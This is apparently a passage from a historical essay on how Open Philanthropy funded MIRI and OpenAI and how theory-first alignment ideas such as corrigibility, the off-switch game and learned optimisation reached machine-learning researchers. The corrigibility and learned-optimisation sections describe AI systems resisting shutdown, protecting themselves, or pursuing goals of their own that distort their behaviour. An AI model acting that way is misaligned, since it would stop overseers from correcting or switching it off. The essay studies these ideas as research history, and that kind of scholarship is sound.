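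The order of events supports this explanation. The programme officer had recently written that he was ambivalent about MIRI growing, so something probably changed, and the review is the only new evidence about MIRI's research that Open Philanthropy mentioned. But Open Philanthropy also said it would not generally make such a grant based on one review, and pointed to its existing reasons for supporting MIRI.

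The two grants are good evidence that Open Philanthropy's advisers did not control its decisions. On balance, their opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it more than doubled MIRI's yearly funding anyway. Machine learning researchers did act as gatekeepers, since a theory-first result needed one of them to vouch for it, but in this case one did.

There is also little sign that the funder's doubts changed what MIRI worked on. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that impressive results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda would be one way to justify continued funding. If the money had influenced MIRI's choice of research, that agenda should have grown, but it ended when two of its authors left. MIRI received the larger grant because of a result from its old agenda.

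The earlier decision slowed MIRI's growth. If the larger offer would have added four to six researchers immediately, its rejection deprived MIRI of at most five to seven researcher-years in the 14 months before the next grant. The true loss was smaller, because hiring takes time and the $500,000 paid for some research.

People still disagree about what MIRI would have done with more money. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on alignment research, one reader challenged the belief that it would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving "Friendly AI". In the plans it gave Open Philanthropy in 2016, MIRI proposed to expand its research staff and spend any money beyond that on prizes for solving open technical questions. Plans written at the time are usually better evidence than memories ten years later, although MIRI had reason to make its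 plans sound sensible to a funder.

### The OpenAI partnership

Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in March 2017. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

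| | MIRI, 2016 | OpenAI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What Open Philanthropy assessed | Five research results, and MIRI's management and budget | Its leadership, talent and place among leading laboratories |
| Outside technical reviewers | Eight | None mentioned |
| Main benefit it hoped for | A small chance of very valuable research, and more variety in the field | A part in how a leading laboratory handled safety |
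| Advisers' connections | Christiano had worked with MIRI | Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI |

Open Philanthropy argued that the few organisations at the forefront of AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that working closely with one of them would do more good than supporting any particular line of research. Its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates came largely from its technical advisers. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

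The grant could have come from a preference for ML-grounded safety research, a wish to influence a leading company, or personal ties. A funder mainly interested in the research would probably have accepted OpenAI's original request and paid for safety work. The choice of general support and a board seat fits the wish for influence much better. The role of personal ties is harder to assess, because a stranger who believed the published argument might have made the same grant. The disclosure confirms a conflict of interest but doesn't show how much it affected the decision.

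In the comments on Dewey's post, one reader complained that all four advisers on the MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Open Philanthropy, the reader added, seemed not to have consulted comparable critics about OpenAI. Another commenter, who supported the OpenAI grant though he was critical of deep learning, agreed that the public explanation reflected poorly on the funder. But he couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano. The first reader then named several people, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Vadim Kosoy.

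The comparison shows a difference in scrutiny, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI's safety research to be better, because the published case for the grant hardly depended on that research. The two decisions shared the assumption that safety work should happen close to the most advanced AI. The ML-grounded group already worked that way, so the assumption favoured it even when nobody was comparing research agendas.

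### How MIRI influenced its critics

Open Philanthropy might not have funded AI safety without MIRI. Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016) describes in unusual detail how the argument reached him. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell (the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew), he met people who told him about Yudkowsky's views. He found the subject interesting but assumed that experts had good reasons for ignoring it. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, arguing among other things that future AI might work as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that pursues goals.

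Karnofsky began to change his mind after moving to San Francisco in 2013, when he learned that many AI researchers had no particular counterargument and had just not taken an interest. The biggest shift followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it was published, thought it made much the same case as MIRI but more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss it. But it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that the alignment problem was real. Karnofsky's new view was strengthened by a conference in early 2015 and by learning about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which made agents look easier to build and harder to inspect than he had assumed.

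Karnofsky had access to MIRI's argument for about seven years before the reaction of AI researchers persuaded him to accept it. But he had first heard the argument from MIRI's supporters, and he wrote in 2016 that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about the issues more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy also said that talks with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk. Theory-first researchers therefore helped persuade the field's largest funder that the problem mattered, and ML-grounded researchers then had more influence over which solutions it preferred.

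Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money in recognition of its early work on the value alignment problem. They also credited it with inspiring and assisting other researchers. MIRI had given substantial early support to SPARC, a mathematics camp for high school students. According to Filan (2021), Christiano was one of SPARC's co-founders.

Several people on the ML-grounded side had closer contact with theory-first work than their job titles suggest. In October 2013, more than two years before *Concrete Problems*, Steinhardt and Amodei discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, according to a list of past exchanges published by MIRI (2016). A commenter on Dewey's post said that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning. The references in Soares's reply support this, as they include a 2015 paper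 on the foundations of game theory by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano. Leike wrote a follow-up with Taylor and Fallenstein in 2016, the year he joined DeepMind.

These links show that the two groups talked and sometimes worked together, but not that MIRI chose Christiano's or Leike's later problems. Christiano told Dewey's readers that many difficulties in his approach would also arise in MIRI's. For example, both needed to prevent a system that predicts well on familiar cases from failing badly on new ones. But he saw this as a reason to study the shared difficulties instead of decision theory, self-reference or logical uncertainty, which made up much of MIRI's agenda.

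### Corrigibility

In an email that Soares published with his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety mostly meant clearer concepts. He expected MIRI to influence other researchers through simple ideas, which he thought would do more than difficult proofs to decide "the battle for the hearts of future grad students". One such idea was Armstrong's proposal for making an agent indifferent to being switched off. Before that, people had often joked that an AI's off switch might be dangerous to the person holding it. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found that the proposal didn't work, but Yudkowsky still thought it a great advance on the joke, because it turned a vague worry into a problem that someone could try to solve.

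The off-switch problem did reach researchers outside MIRI. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell at Berkeley considered a robot that is unsure how much a person would value an action. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Call the action's value to the person *U*, and let switching off be worth 0. If the person knows *U* and allows the action only when it is positive, then

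$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \geq\ \max(E[U],0)$$

The left side is the robot's expected value from waiting, and the right side is the best it can do by deciding alone. If *U* is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let the person keep control of the switch. That reason disappears if the robot is certain of *U*, and it weakens if the person makes mistakes.

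The Berkeley researchers cited MIRI's *Corrigibility* paper, used its term, and described its method of making an agent indifferent to the switch. They said their own robot differed because it was designed to allow for errors in its objective. They took up the same problem and explained how their solution differed from MIRI's, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared word or an entry in a reference list. They might have reached the problem without MIRI, since Steve Omohundro, whom they also cited, had already argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves.

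Dewey saw the same pattern more widely in 2017. Researchers at CHAI were publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify human values, and Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work. Open Philanthropy's advisers had consistently found these topics more promising than highly reliable agent design, which had no comparable following. Other researchers mostly took up MIRI's descriptions of what could go wrong, and much less of its theory of ideal reasoning, where most of its research effort went.

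### Learned optimisation

Both groups discussed the idea of learned optimisation. One of the theory-first topics on Dewey's list was a problem with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program that might be generating the data. Some of those programs could contain intelligent agents with their own goals, and the agents might have a reason to distort the predictions. Commenting on Dewey's post, Christiano said that Solomonoff induction and logical induction had reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning, and that a solution for one would probably help with the other.

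Two years later, Hubinger and colleagues wrote about trained networks with objectives of their own. They noted that earlier writing had often used the term "optimization daemons", which they considered misleading and hoped to replace. Yudkowsky had written about the problem under that name, so a search for the new vocabulary would miss part of the idea's origin. But MIRI doesn't deserve all the credit, because some of the paper's authors worked elsewhere.

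The idea later reached plainly ML-grounded research. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always sat at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. This resembles the example of the maze with red doors. The researchers cited the 2019 paper and took up its worry about wrong goals, but not its explanation of where such goals might come from. They studied how the agents behaved, so they did not need to show that the networks contained an internal search.

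Richard Ngo made a related complaint in 2026. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him as saying that the field gave up clarity about advanced AI to conform to machine learning's way of describing the world. The coin experiment gives him some support, because it left out the most theoretical part of the idea. But the field also gained something, because researchers could now demonstrate a failure that had been hypothetical. The experiment came after 2019, so it isn't evidence that learned optimisation had changed the field's agenda by then.

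### Decisions that left no record

These cases are well documented because they were unusual. Open Philanthropy wrote at length about MIRI in 2016 because its work was hard to assess, and about OpenAI because the grant was large and had an unusual structure. It explained the larger 2017 grant to MIRI in only a few paragraphs. The grantees read the 2016 MIRI and OpenAI explanations before publication, and the staff who investigated those grants reviewed the text but did not write it. Such documents are good evidence of a funder's public reasons but may omit private ones.

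Tracing borrowed ideas is similarly biased toward influence that leaves a record. It picks up a citation of *Corrigibility* but misses a student who drops a theoretical project after talking to a supervisor. Companies publish little about why their safety teams chose one problem over another, so process tracing can easily make Open Philanthropy's decisions look more important than DeepMind's because more is published about them.

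For a fairer sample, an analyst could draw 30 safety papers from before 2020 at random, ask the authors why they chose the problem and what they would otherwise have worked on, and check the answers against old emails, grant proposals and drafts. Some authors would misremember, and some would prefer to credit their own judgement. But the sample would include people who changed direction because of a conversation and people whom neither group had influenced.
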